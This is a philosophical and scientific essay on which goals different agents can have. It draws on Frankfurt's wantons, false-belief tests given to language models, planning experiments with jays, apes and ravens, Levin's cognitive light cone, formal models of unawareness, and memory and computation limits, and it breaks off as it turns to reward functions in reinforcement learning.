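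Conflicting desires are not enough for a second-order volition. According to the lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a wanton can want the drug and also want not to take it, perhaps because it makes him ill, but he has no preference about which desire wins. A dog that wants the sausage on the table and also wants to avoid a scolding might hesitate for a long time without having any view about its own appetite.

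Wanting to change one's behaviour differs from wanting to change one's desires, much as wanting the guard to leave differs from wanting him to believe something. A man who wants to stop taking a drug has a goal about his behaviour, and a locked cabinet would achieve it. But a man who secretly hopes that his brother's business will fail, and never acts on the hope, may still want to be rid of it. No change in his behaviour would satisfy him, because he already does nothing wrong. To have this goal, he must be able to represent the hope as one of his own desires and as something he could be without.

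Being good at reasoning isn't enough to give an agent a view about which of its desires it should act on. Frankfurt allows that a wanton, who has no such view, may reason and deliberate very well about how to get what he wants. If a wanton wants to avoid a drug and can represent his own craving for it, good planning would probably lead him to see the craving as an obstacle, and so to want less of it as a means of avoiding the drug. He would still lack a view about which desire he should act on. The threshold therefore concerns the ability to represent and assess one's own desires, which an agent could lack entirely while being excellent at planning.

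Frankfurt, though, counts anyone who lacks second-order volitions as a wanton, even someone who could form them. An adult who has never cared which of his desires wins might start to care tomorrow, so second-order volitions are in his goal space. They more plausibly lie outside a dog's. An agent that becomes able to form them need not lose any goal it could hold before. The unwilling addict still wants the drug as much as the wanton addict does, even though he wants not to act on that desire. He could also form desires about his second-order volitions, and Frankfurt thought that only common sense and fatigue stop people from forming desires of ever higher orders.

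### Language models and Max's chocolate

Researchers have given language models the same kind of false-belief tests they give children. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes how Michal Kosinski tested GPT-4, a model from 2023, on forty stories. An assistant who didn't know the study's purpose wrote new stories for the test so that the model couldn't have memorised the answers. GPT-4 did about as well as six-year-olds. Tomer Ullman had shown that small changes to such stories could make its predecessor, GPT-3.5, fail. In one of his stories, a person looks at a transparent bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 predicted that the person would believe the bag contained chocolate, even though the popcorn was visible.

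Those scores are now out of date, and researchers have become more interested in what the tests measure. Matthew Riemer and colleagues argued in a 2025 position paper that most theory-of-mind benchmarks for language models are broken because they check whether a model can predict what a person will do, not whether it adapts to that person. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (2026) looks at how models act, not only at how they answer questions, and reports specific weaknesses in how they model their own minds. If that is right, goals about its own desires might be harder for such a system to have than goals about other people's beliefs.

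A model that passes every version of the test, including the transparent bag, can represent what Max believes or do something that works equally well. So if it can't have the goal of making Max believe something, an inability to represent his beliefs isn't the reason. But passing the test doesn't show that it has this goal, just as a crime novelist can work out what the victim of a swindle thinks at each stage without wanting anyone to be deceived.

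Evidence of the goal would have to come from what the model does when it could affect somebody's beliefs. If its goal were for a visitor to believe the museum was closed, it would try another argument when the first one failed, and stop once he was convinced. It would also keep going if he said "fine" and walked away still thinking the museum was open.

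## Goals set in the distant future

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein grants that a dog can believe its master is at the door. He then asks whether it can also believe that its master will come the day after tomorrow and, if not, what the dog can't do. A dog shows the first belief by running into the hall. It is hard to think of anything it could do on Monday to show that it expects its master on Wednesday, rather than on Tuesday or no particular day. Even a dog that waits in the hall every Wednesday may be responding to something about that day, without having expected anything on Monday.

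A dog can want its master back, but to want him back on Wednesday, it would need some way to single out Wednesday in advance. Wittgenstein suggests that hope, at least, is possible only for those who have mastered a language.

Many animals do things whose benefits come much later. A young squirrel buries nuts in its first autumn, before it has seen a winter. A hiker who packs a coat on a hot morning is preparing for a need she can think about but doesn't yet feel. A forester who plants oaks that nobody will fell for 150 years wants something she will never see.

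The squirrel can store acorns without representing the winter, just as the digger wasp can feed her young without wanting to. *Wild Orangutan Males Plan and Communicate Their Travel Direction* points out that innate responses to cues can time an animal's behaviour almost perfectly even over long periods, as in migration. An acorn that the squirrel forgets may grow into an oak that outlives it by centuries, but the squirrel didn't aim at that either.

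### Needs that an animal does not yet feel

The *Bischof-Köhler hypothesis*, named after the psychologist Doris Bischof-Köhler, holds that only humans can act for a need they don't feel at the time. A cat that had just eaten and was preparing for tomorrow's hunger would be a counterexample, but a hungry cat waiting at a mouse hole is not, because, as Science News' *Bird Plans* explains, it is already hunting. The reasoning behind this test, according to *Route-planning and the comparative study of future-thinking* (Thom and Clayton, 2015), is that if a creature can experience a future scene in its imagination, the hunger or thirst it would feel there can influence what it does now.

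In 2006, Mariam Naqshbandi and William Roberts tested the hypothesis by offering squirrel monkeys a large or a small helping of dates, which make them thirsty. They removed the monkeys' water before each choice and returned it sooner if a monkey chose the small helping. The monkeys came to prefer the small helping, although they weren't thirsty when they chose. Rats didn't learn to do this. But the monkeys changed their choice over repeated trials, so they may only have learned to associate large helpings with thirst.

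The best-known test involved western scrub jays, which hide food and come back for it later. They will hide stones if they have no food, so where they hide things is more informative than whether they do. Mongabay's *Birds plan for the future* (2007) describes how Nicola Clayton and her colleagues kept eight jays in two compartments on alternate mornings, giving them breakfast in one but not the other. The birds could eat freely for the rest of the day. One evening, the researchers unexpectedly gave them pine nuts that they could hide in either compartment. The jays hid about three times as many in the one without breakfast.

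*Episodic memory in animals?* (Zentall, 2025) describes a second experiment in which one compartment always had peanuts for breakfast and the other always had dog kibble. In the evening the jays hid more kibble in the peanut compartment and more peanuts in the kibble compartment, though nobody had trained them to do either.

The first result doesn't require the jays to think about the next day, since they might tend to hide food where they have been hungry. That tendency can't explain the second result, because the birds had eaten in both places. But a tendency to hide each food where there has been little of it would explain both results, and it would be useful in the wild.

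It is also unclear whether the jays lacked the relevant need when they hid the food, as a test of the hypothesis requires. In later experiments, birds ate one food until they were tired of it and then chose what to store. Before they could retrieve the stored food, the experimenters would feed them the other food until they were tired of that, so the best choice was the food they didn't want when storing. The review *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* counts the success of scrub jays and Eurasian jays in such experiments as clear evidence against the hypothesis. But it reports that Canada jays failed the breakfast test, and that some of the work on future needs has failed to replicate.

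If the successful results hold up, some jays can prepare for a desire they don't have yet, though they may still have no concept of any time later than their next meal.

### Saving a tool overnight

The psychologist Endel Tulving proposed the *spoon test*, which doesn't depend on an animal's instinct to store food. The animal must pick up a tool in one place to use later in another. *Neuroscientist’s Behavioral Toolbox for Studying Episodic-Like Memory* recounts the Estonian story behind the test, in which a girl dreams of a pudding she can't eat because she has no spoon. The next night she goes to bed with a spoon under her pillow.

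Mulcahy and Call (2006), in *Apes save tools for future use*, gave a test of this kind to bonobos and orangutans. According to Live Science's *In the Tool Shed, Apes Plan Ahead*, five apes of each species first learned to use a tool to get food from a device. With the food out of reach, they then chose from two suitable and six unsuitable tools and went to a waiting room for an hour. They took suitable tools and brought them back more often than the baseline rate, both in this experiment and in a second one with a 14-hour delay.

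In *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) adapted this design for five hand-raised ravens. The birds learned to open a box by dropping in a stone, and to trade a bottle cap with a person for food. Later they chose from a tray that held the stone or cap and three useless objects, and had to wait before they could use what they had chosen. In the last two experiments, the tray also held a piece of food they could eat immediately, but they could get a better reward by using the stone or cap later.

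| Experiment | Delay | Stone | Bottle cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 minutes | Used in 79% of trials | Traded 78% of those chosen |
| 2 | 17 hours | Used in 89% of trials | Traded in 96% of trials |
| 3, with food on the tray | 15 minutes | Chosen in 74% of trials | Chosen in 73% of trials |
| 4, with food on the tray | None | Chosen in 100% of trials | Chosen in 100% of trials |

One female found a way to open the box without a stone and took no further part in the stone trials. Kabadayi and Osvath emphasise that every raven chose the right object on its first trial, before it could have learned that waiting would be rewarded. They also argue that the difference between the last two experiments shows the birds took the delay into account. A raven that valued the stone only for itself should have chosen it equally often in both.

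These experiments are a weaker test of the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis than the ones in which jays stored food they were tired of. An ape that likes fruit probably already wants some when it picks up the tool, and has to wait for it. Zentall still counts the ape and raven results against the hypothesis, but they would be better evidence that an animal can act on a plan when its object is out of sight until the next day.

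### Ravens that cannot imagine tomorrow

Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, argues that the apes and ravens may not have been planning in this sense either. He ran the experiments on simulated animals that can't imagine anything and only learn values from experience. They store the value v(S→B) of doing B when they perceive S, and the value w(S) of S itself. When doing B leads from S to S′, both values move towards what S′ is worth:

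change in v(S→B) = α · [u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S→B)]

change in w(S) = α · [u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S)]

Here u is an inborn value, high for good food and zero for a stone, and α is the learning rate, which Lind sets at 0.2.

Lind gives the best food a value of 6. This example assumes that the box and the stone start with no value, and it ignores the small costs he attaches to actions. The first time a simulated raven puts the stone in the box and gets food, the box acquires a value of 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. The next time, picking up the stone leads to a box worth 1.2, so the stone acquires a value of 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24. With enough practice, both values approach 6. Taking a useless object starts with a value of 1 and loses a fifth of its current value each time it leads to no reward, so after five attempts its value is about 0.33.

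By the time of the test, the stone is attractive whether or not the box is in sight, and it can be more attractive than food. In the model, the probability of an action is proportional to e^v, where v is the action's value. If taking the stone has reached a value of 6 and taking the small piece of food has a value of 2, the bird will choose the stone e⁴ (about 55) times as often as the food. The bird can then appear to show self-control without thinking about the better food to come.

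The model also explains the ravens' correct first choices, since the values come from training, which included 35 trades with the bottle cap. It explains why they did better without a delay, too. When a raven has to wait, picking up the stone brings no reward at first, which lowers the stone's value, whereas every choice is rewarded when the raven can use the stone immediately.

The simulations matched the main patterns in both studies. When Lind removed the values of the objects and left only the values of actions, the simulated animals failed. So it matters which kind of associative learning critics of these experiments mean.

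The model fits some results badly, though. The real ravens did better with the stone than the simulated ones did. The worst fit is a control experiment in which new apes got a reward just for bringing back the right tool, without using it. Mulcahy and Call meant this to rule out simple learning from reward. The apes brought back a correct tool only 2 times out of 16, less often than the model predicts. Lind suggests the connection between the tool and the reward may have been too obscure for them.

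The model also assumes that the animals know how to hold things and move between rooms. It therefore better explains why a raven picks up a stone than why the raven still has it 17 hours later. According to Kabadayi and Osvath, the ravens had never hidden these objects for later use before their first trials.

Lind concludes only that nobody can rule out his explanation. If it is right, the raven wants the stone for its own sake. Training made the stone valuable to the bird because it led to food, but nothing in the bird represents tomorrow's food, so it has no goal about tomorrow. Its behaviour and Lind's model both still meet the definition of planning in *Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly* (Osvath and Kabadayi, 2018). As Lind quotes it, that definition is making decisions about futures that one can't currently perceive, in domains for which one isn't predisposed.

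Others had similar doubts. Hampton (2019), in *Parallel overinterpretation of behavior of apes and corvids*, denies that the raven study demonstrates planning. Osvath himself had raised the problem in earlier work on apes. Osvath and Persson (2013), in *Great apes can defer exchange*, found that chimpanzees and orangutans could trade a token for food after a considerable delay, but accepted that heavy training might have made the token itself attractive.

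An obvious way to control for association is to offer two objects that have both led to rewards, only one of which will be useful next time. Katherine Dickerson and colleagues tried this with children in 2018. Children aged five to seven usually chose the useful object, but three- and four-year-olds didn't, even though four-year-olds pass ordinary spoon tests. Association may therefore help four-year-olds pass the ordinary tests, and it could presumably help ravens too.

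*New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (2020) tested the same idea in crows. The crows saw one of two devices, chose from five objects five minutes later, and got access to the device ten minutes after that. They chose the right tool for the device they had seen, ignoring tools that had been useful before. A single fixed value for each tool can't explain this, though a learned rule linking each device to its tool might. Critics responded in *New test, old problems*, and the crow researchers replied in *New Caledonian crows' planning behaviour*. The evidence for planning is better than it was in 2007, but it covers only minutes or hours, and nobody has shown that an animal can have a goal for two days ahead.

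### A man who could not picture his future

Tulving also studied a Canadian known as K.C., who suffered severe brain damage in a motorcycle accident. K.C. couldn't remember a single episode from his own life, and when Tulving asked him what he would do the next day, his mind went blank. He still understood clocks and calendars and knew many facts about the world.

If wanting something for next year requires imagining oneself there, K.C. should have had no use for rewards that far away. Donna Kwan and colleagues (2012) tested this by asking him to choose between smaller amounts of money now and larger amounts later. Psychologists often describe such choices with the formula

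V = A / (1 + kD),

where V is what an amount A is worth now if it arrives after a delay D, and k measures impatience. For someone with k = 0.01 per day, $100 in 100 days is worth $100 / (1 + 1) = $50 today. K.C.'s choices were as consistent as those of healthy people, and he was no more impatient than they were. Yet he couldn't imagine what he would do with the money, or explain why he preferred the larger amounts.

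His choices varied systematically with the delay, and to trade an amount against a delay, he had to represent both. Learned value alone wouldn't explain this pattern, although a sceptic could compare him to Lind's raven: he had spent 30 years learning that more money is better, so large sums may have acquired a high value. His case suggests that an agent can give weight to a distant outcome without being able to picture it, though it is only one case, and the money was hypothetical.

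K.C. may still have been bad at getting what he wanted. *Neuroscientist's Behavioral Toolbox for Studying Episodic-Like Memory* reports that people who lose the ability to recall episodes almost always have trouble planning as well. Someone like him might want to have money next year but fail to save any because he never thinks about the times he will be tempted to spend it. He would still hold the goal but be less able to pursue it.

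Goals beyond one's lifetime are a further reason to think that long-range goals don't depend on imagining one's future experiences. The forester can't look forward to seeing her oaks felled in 150 years, because she won't be there. She may picture the scene as a spectator, but she could also want the trees to be there without picturing anything. She needs to be able to represent a time after her death, and that representation has to be able to affect what she plants today. She doesn't even need to know that she will die, since a child who thought she would live for ever could want the same forest.

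Lind's kind of learning couldn't produce this goal directly, because nobody learns from a reward that arrives after their death. It could make her plant trees for the praise she gets now. But praise is a much less plausible explanation if she would also plant them in secret, and would switch to another species if she learned that oaks won't survive the next century's climate. No experiment has found anything comparable in another animal.

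### The cognitive light cone

In physics, the light cone of an event contains all the places and times that a signal from it could reach. The biologist Michael Levin uses a similar picture for goals. The largest goal, in space and time, that an agent can represent and work towards sets the boundary of its *cognitive light cone*. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)*, Levin (2022) stresses that the cone measures the size of goals, not how far the agent can sense. For example, an astronomer can see a galaxy without having any goals for it.

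A bacterium follows local gradients and has little memory, so its cone is tiny. A dog remembers more and can look further ahead, but Levin thinks it can't care about what will happen in the next town in two weeks. People can devote their lives to causes of enormous scale, including ones that will outlast them.

Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, use sugar to illustrate the range of goals. A bacterium tracks the sugar around it. A person can buy sugar for a cake, but can also work to stabilise world food prices over the coming century. They place groups of cells between these two, such as those that regrow an axolotl's leg after an injury. Each cell deals with conditions over microns and minutes, while the group works towards a whole leg.

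Levin counts these as goals because he accepts simple feedback loops as the most basic kind of goal. Views differ on this, as the thermostat case showed. On a stricter account, the bacterium has no cone, and the leg is just something its cells produce. The disagreement matters less for the dog and the human.

Neither paper explains how to measure a cone. An experimenter can test an axolotl by removing its leg and seeing whether it grows back. Testing whether an agent has a goal about next week requires changing what it expects next week and seeing whether it acts differently today. The jay experiments did this for the following morning. Nobody seems to have done it for a dog and the next town, so Levin's remark about dogs is a plausible guess.

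Even a successful test makes it hard to quantify how far ahead an agent's goals reach. The ravens waited 17 hours because that was the longest delay anyone tried, so the result is at most a lower bound on their reach. Lind's simulated birds pass the same test without representing any future time, so on Levin's definition they have no goal about tomorrow. The test measures how far ahead behaviour reaches, but other evidence is needed to show that a goal explains that behaviour. The same is true of the task lengths researchers report for AI systems. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that these track behaviour without specifying what a goal is.

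Pezzulo and Levin intend the cone to capture the idea that the scope of an agent's goals shows how sophisticated it is. If sophistication is measured by the size of an agent's goals, more sophisticated agents have larger goals by definition, so the increase from bacterium to human isn't evidence that more capable agents can have more distant goals. To test that claim, researchers would have to measure something else, such as memory or the ability to solve new problems, and then see whether agents that do better on it also have larger cones. Some wouldn't, such as a chess program that can plan far better than its owner within a game but has no goals about anything after the game ends.

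In the 2026 paper, Pezzulo and Levin also drop the suggestion that cones differ only in size. They describe the cone as having many dimensions, including the complexity of goals and the range of other beings an agent cares about, and say that these don't have to increase together. Their example is the honeybee, which can navigate over large distances but may not look far ahead in time.

Suppose a bee can aim for flowers three kilometres away but not for anything later than this afternoon, while a caged jay can prepare for tomorrow's breakfast in the next compartment but has no goals outside the cage. Neither animal's cone contains the other's, because each has a goal that the other cannot have.

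An agent whose cone contains another's may still be unable to hold all of the other's goals. The cone of someone working on food prices in 2100 easily covers the few microns and minutes that matter to a bacterium. But the cone only marks the outer limit of what this person can aim at, so they may be unable to want what the bacterium wants, if it wants anything.

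## Why richer vocabularies and larger memories admit more goals

An animal that could represent both distant flowers and the next morning could presumably have the bee's goal or the jay's. It could also have goals that neither of them can have, such as being at the distant flowers the next morning. This suggests that an agent that can draw more distinctions can have a strictly larger set of goals, because it has more outcomes to aim at and can still aim at any of the old ones by ignoring the new distinctions.

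Some economists have built models in which this argument can be proved. They wanted to study people who have never thought of some possibility, such as an investor who overlooks one of a firm's liabilities, not goals. But the models apply to goals too, because a person can't aim at a possibility that has never occurred to her. Below, an agent's *vocabulary* means the set of distinctions it can draw, whether or not it has words for them.

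### Erasing facts

The standard model of uncertainty uses a single set of states, each describing one way the world might be. People may not know which state is the actual one, but they can all think about every state. In *Interactive Unawareness*, Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2005) showed how to model people who can't think about some states, using several sets of states that describe the world in different amounts of detail. According to *A Canonical Model for Interactive Unawareness*, such sets arise naturally if each state is a consistent list of statements in some language, and adding any other statement from that language would create a contradiction.

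Suppose the only facts are whether a room is warm or cold and whether somebody has kept or broken a promise. An agent that can distinguish only warm from cold has two states. An agent that can also tell kept promises from broken ones has four. A *projection* maps the four states to the two by dropping whatever the poorer vocabulary can't express, so "warm and kept" and "warm and broken" both become "warm".

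Running the projection backwards takes a goal from the poorer vocabulary to the richer one. The goal "warm" becomes the goal of reaching either "warm and kept" or "warm and broken". In general, let r be the projection from the richer set of states S′ to the poorer set S, and let D be the states in S that would satisfy the goal. In the richer vocabulary, the states that satisfy it are

r⁻¹(D) = {s in S′ : r(s) is in D}.

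Two different goals in S remain different in S′, because every state in S is the projection of at least one state in S′. Rankings carry over too. The richer agent can rank its four states by warmth alone and treat states that differ only in promises as tied.

In the other direction, the projection loses information. The states that satisfy "kept" are "warm and kept" and "cold and kept". With promises erased, the goal becomes "warm or cold", which is true whatever happens. The goal "warm and kept" becomes "warm", which can be satisfied even if somebody breaks the promise. Whenever a projection merges two states, the richer agent can aim at one and avoid the other, but no goal in the poorer vocabulary distinguishes them. So the richer vocabulary has all the goals of the poorer one and at least one more.

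Schipper (2011) shows in *Preference-Based Unawareness* how unawareness would appear in someone's choices. An event is *null* for a person if changing what she would receive in that event never affects her preferences. If she is certain that her friend will break a promise, she doesn't care what she would be paid if he kept it, but she does care what she would be paid if he broke it, so only his keeping it is null. If she has no idea of promises, both events are null. Schipper proves that, in these models, a person is unaware of an event exactly when both the event and its negation are null for her.

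This test distinguishes lacking a concept from not caring about it. Someone who understands promises but doesn't care whether people keep them would still accept a free bet that pays ten dollars if her friend keeps his promise. A dog lacks the concept of a promise, so no such bet could interest it, and no amount of meat could get it to keep a promise to the dead.

The definition of unawareness in these models is open to an objection, though. Heifetz and his colleagues count a person as unaware of something if she doesn't know it and doesn't know that she doesn't know it. In *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, Holliday (2024) considers an investor who wrongly thinks he knows that a firm is profitable. He doesn't know that it is profitable, because it isn't, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know. By this definition he is unaware of the firm's profitability, even though he may want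 the firm to be profitable.

Holliday therefore models awareness separately from knowledge. The argument for strict growth still holds, since an agent that is aware of everything another agent is aware of, and of something more, can aim at everything the other can and at something more. But an agent may be able to hold a specific goal before a more general one, because the general goal can require a richer vocabulary. Holliday points out that someone can think about Ann and Bob playing a Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone) without having the concept of a correlated equilibrium, which is more general because it includes every Nash equilibrium. Similarly, a sheep may be able to want grass but not vegetation.

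### Counting the goals

The number of possible goals grows very quickly as an agent learns to recognise more facts. The table counts goals in two ways, as sets of states to aim at and as rankings of all the states from best to worst, with ties allowed. The arithmetic is only an illustration and doesn't come from the papers on unawareness.

| Yes-or-no facts | States | Sets of states | Rankings with ties |
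|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 75 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 545,835 |

With n facts there are 2ⁿ states, and a goal can include or exclude each of them, which gives 2 to the power 2ⁿ sets. To count rankings, choose which k states tie for first place and then rank the rest. If R(m) is the number of rankings of m states and R(0) = 1, then

R(m) = Σₖ C(m, k) · R(m − k), for k from 1 to m,

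where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k states out of m. For four states this comes to 4 × 13 + 6 × 3 + 4 × 1 + 1 = 75.

If the two facts are whether the room is warm and whether somebody has kept a promise, a vocabulary with only warmth can express 4 of the 16 sets: "warm", "cold", "warm or cold", and the empty set, which no state satisfies. A vocabulary with only promises adds "kept" and "broken". The other ten sets involve both facts, such as "warm and kept" or "warm exactly when kept". An agent that could draw both distinctions but couldn't combine them could aim at only 6 of the 16 sets. In the models, agents combine facts perfectly, but an animal that responds to one cue at a time may gain much less from learning a new distinction.

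The totals also include trivial goals. "Warm or cold" is satisfied whatever happens, nothing can satisfy the empty set, and an agent that ranks all states equally doesn't care which one occurs. Removing the two trivial sets from each row leaves 2, 14 and 254. Most of those would be very strange goals, and we can't infer from the count which goals real agents form.

The count is too low in other ways. All impossible goals count as one because they all correspond to the empty set, although making the number of apples both even and odd seems different from disproving modus ponens. The count also leaves out how strongly an agent prefers one state to another. With at least three states, including strength of preference gives infinitely many goals.

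### Dollars and yuan

The proof of strict growth works only if one vocabulary contains the other. Guerdjikova, Piermont and Quiggin (2026), in *Do You Know What I Mean?*, describe two people who talk about the price of oil. One thinks in steps of 10 dollars and the other in steps of 100 yuan, and in the example 100 yuan equals exactly 15 dollars. Both can express the range from $60 to $90, which equals ¥400 to ¥600. But the range from ¥500 to ¥700 equals $75 to $105, which the person who thinks in dollars can't express exactly.

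She can approximate it in two ways. The *inner translation* is the most general statement in her language that implies the original, here $80 to $100. The *outer translation* is the most specific statement in her language that the original implies, here $70 to $110. If the yuan trader hired her to keep the price between ¥500 and ¥700, she could aim for the inner range and needlessly avoid a price of $77, or aim for the outer range and accept a price of $72, which he doesn't want. If she thinks the price has a 50% chance of being in the inner range and an 80% chance of being in the outer range, she can say only that his chance of getting what he wants is between 50% and 80%.

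Suppose the price must be between $0 and $60. The dollar trader can distinguish six ranges, which gives her 2⁶ = 64 sets of prices to aim at. The yuan trader can distinguish four ranges, which gives him 16. Their ranges share only the boundary at $30, so they have just 4 sets in common. She has four times as many possible goals as he does, but she lacks 12 of his 16.

The same may be true of humans and dogs. A dog that can tell two people's day-old trails apart by scent can aim to follow the right one, but a human who can't smell the difference can't single out either trail that way.

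A person who used both dollars and yuan could, in principle, distinguish eight ranges between $0 and $60, which gives 256 sets. The two traders have only 76 between them because neither can combine boundaries from both scales. Guerdjikova and her colleagues prove that such a joint vocabulary exists whenever translation between two languages satisfies a few conditions, such as that the inner translation always implies the outer one.

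Their result for the nested case is the clearest formal statement of the growth claim. One speaker is less aware than another, in their sense, if and only if the other speaker can translate everything the first can say exactly. Writing T⁻ and T⁺ for inner and outer translation from the poorer language into the richer one, this means

T⁻(λ) = T⁺(λ) for every statement λ in the poorer language.

So any goal that an agent can state in the poorer language has an exact counterpart in the richer one. A finer scale is not enough to meet this condition. A trader who switches from 10-dollar steps to 5-dollar steps meets it, but one who switches to 4-dollar steps does not, because she can no longer express the range from $10 to $20.

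### Splitting old possibilities

When a person's awareness grows, her new vocabulary might always contain her old one. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson defends a version of this view, on which becoming aware of something means becoming able to make a finer distinction. The main example is someone who has received a wrapped book and wonders whether it is a novel or a collection of poems, but has never heard of short stories. If she later realises that poems can be in prose or verse, the possibility "poems" splits in two. Most philosophers agree about that case. The case where she learns about short stories is disputed, because these weren't among the possibilities she was considering.

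De Canson already had a third possibility, "something other than a novel or poems". Learning about short stories splits it into "short stories" and "something else again". Three possibilities gave her 8 sets to aim at, and four give her 16, including the original 8. She could already hope for something other than a novel or poems, but she couldn't hope for short stories in particular until she learned about them.

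Critics say that nobody can sensibly assign a probability to "something else", because it has no content of its own. *The Nature of Awareness Growth* answers that people often know something relevant about it. Suppose a reader is given a book by a friend who loves experimental literature. She has good reason to expect something other than a novel or poems, and she may find that easier to judge than whether a novel is more likely than poems.

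This view makes the retention claim true of vocabularies by definition, because splitting possibilities never removes a proposition. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, think growing awareness is better described as replacing the old set of possibilities with a new one. They imagine someone going to the cinema who expects a film in French or German, and either a thriller or a comedy. If she realises that the language could be easy or difficult, her four possibilities split into eight. If she instead remembers that there are also dramas, she goes from four possibilities to six without splitting any. They also argue that her understanding of each old proposition changes, because the proposition now stands in different relations to others.

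Suppose she had wanted to see anything but a thriller. Before she thought of dramas, only a comedy would have fit, but now a drama does too. On the view that awareness grows by splitting, her goal had included dramas all along, because "not a thriller" already covered whatever she hadn't thought of. The model of translation implies the opposite in a similar case. Guerdjikova and her colleagues describe a Spanish speaker who has never heard of platypuses and assumes that no mammal lays eggs. The speaker's word for "mammal" translates exactly as "mammal that doesn't lay eggs", so a wish for a mammal would not have included a platypus.

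It may be impossible to say which description fits what she wanted at the time. But the richer vocabulary can express both "comedy" and "comedy or drama", and both "mammal" and "mammal that doesn't lay eggs", so she can still have the goal on either reading. She could lose the goal only if a change left her with no equivalent for an old term.

### Preferences that stay the same

Even if an agent can still express an old goal, it may no longer have it. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, assume that tastes survive the growth of awareness. Someone who would rather have a cup of tea than toss a coin for coffee or nothing must still prefer the tea after she discovers hot chocolate. More exactly, her ranking of gambles over the old outcomes stays the same. If U is her utility function before the discovery and U* is the one after it, then, with suitable scaling,

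U*(p) = U(p) for every gamble p over the old outcomes.

The new function only adds values for gambles that involve the new outcome. Karni and Vierø also assume that discovering an outcome doesn't change the agent's preferences between actions that differ only in situations she had already considered possible. So if she thought one old possibility was twice as likely as another, she still does. Steele and Stefánsson deny that rationality always requires this.

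These are assumptions about what people actually want, and some are probably false of many people, who stop liking tea once they have tried hot chocolate. The retention claim requires only that she *could* keep preferring tea, which is a much weaker assumption. The model supports this by showing that someone could keep all her old preferences and add new ones without inconsistency, but it doesn't show that every real agent could.

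The model also shows which discoveries provide new outcomes to want. With two actions and two outcomes, there are four states. Adding a third outcome, as "none of the above" did, raises the number to nine. Adding a third action instead raises it to eight, because each old state splits in two, one for each outcome the new action could lead to. Nuclear power is an example of a new action. People wanted electricity long before anyone could produce it by splitting atoms, so the discovery gave them a new means of getting it rather than a new outcome to want. Someone might still want to take a new action for its own sake, as climbers do when they try a new route.

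A person can also learn how actions lead to outcomes without becoming aware of anything new. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the water bred the mosquitoes that spread yellow fever. Once people understood the connection, they could fight the disease much more effectively, but the doctors had already wanted their patients to be free of it.

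### How many goals fit in a memory

Bostrom remarks that complex motivations need memory. Memory also limits how many different goals an agent can have. If an agent stores its goal in k bits and the rest of the agent is fixed, it can have at most 2ᵏ different goals, because k bits have only that many patterns. Three bits allow at most 8 goals, and four allow at most 16. Adding a fourth bit keeps all the goals available with three if the rest of the agent reads the old patterns as before when the new bit is zero.

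Memory limits which goals an agent can store, because the number of possible goals grows much faster than the number of facts the agent knows about. With 30 yes-or-no facts, a goal can be any set of the 2³⁰ possible states, and storing an arbitrary set takes one bit per state, or about 134 megabytes. An agent with only a thousand bits can store goals with short descriptions, such as "fact 17 is true", but not almost all of the others its vocabulary allows. A richer vocabulary therefore lets an agent store few additional goals unless it also has enough memory.

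The limit is on how many goals fit in a memory, not which ones. A robot whose program already deals with promises might have a single switch that makes it either keep or break all of them. The goal takes only one bit because the rest of the robot handles the complicated parts. To show that a *particular* goal needs a certain amount of memory, we have to look at what the agent must keep track of.

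Suppose a shop has a machine that should ring a bell for every seventh visitor, and all visitors look the same to it. After three visitors the bell is due in four more, and after five it is due in two more. If the machine were in the same state both times, it would behave the same way from then on and ring at the wrong time at least once. The same argument applies to any other pair of positions in the count, so the machine needs at least seven states. Seven are enough, because it can cycle through them. In general, acting on every nth visitor needs n states, which take 3 bits of memory for n = 7 and 7 bits for n = 100. A machine with 100 states can also act on every seventh visitor, using seven of its states, but a machine with seven states can't act on every hundredth.

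The machine would need less memory if the shop gave each visitor a numbered ticket, because it would no longer have to store the count. A shopkeeper who loses count can still want to give every hundredth visitor a present, and he may be annoyed with himself when he realises that he has missed one. So the argument sets a strict limit on what an agent can do without outside help, but it limits what the agent can want only if wanting requires being able to keep count.

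### More time to think

The *time hierarchy theorem*, a standard result in computer science, shows that greater speed can strictly enlarge the set of problems computers can solve. It concerns yes-or-no problems with inputs of any length, such as deciding whether a number is prime. Suppose that one class of computers may take f(n) steps on an input of length n and another may take g(n), where both functions are reasonably well-behaved. If g(n) grows faster than f(n) · log f(n), the second class can solve every problem that the first can, as well as some that the first can't. This holds, for example, when the first class may take about n² steps and the second about n³.

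The first part is easy, because a computer with extra time doesn't have to use it. The proof of the second part constructs a problem that defeats every slower program. A faster computer takes the text of a slower program as its input, works out how that program would answer when given its own text, and gives the opposite answer. No slower program can give the same answers as the faster computer on every input, because each one disagrees with it at least once. (The full proof has to ensure that the faster computer has enough time to finish.)

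The theorem doesn't apply if input length is limited, because there are then only finitely many questions and a slow computer could look up each answer in a table. For inputs of up to 100 bits, the table would have more than 10³⁰ entries, which is too many for a real agent to store, so the obstacle is then a lack of memory as well as a lack of time. Real agents only meet inputs of limited length, so the theorem can only suggest what to expect of them.

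The theorem is also about solving problems, not wanting to solve them. A slow agent could store a short goal like "Answer every question of this kind correctly" and work towards it for years without succeeding. But a lack of time may stop an agent from having a goal at all if the agent must do a long calculation before the goal can affect any of its choices, as in Armstrong's example of an agent that takes twenty years to look up what it wants.

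### Seventeen ways to state an objective

In reinforcement learning, designers usually state an agent's objective as a *Markov reward*, a number that depends only on the latest step. The agent tries to maximise the total it expects to receive, with later rewards counting for less. If all visitors look alike, such a reward can't favour the seventh visitor over the sixth unless the agent's surroundings include a record of how many have come. Designers have therefore developed other ways to state objectives.

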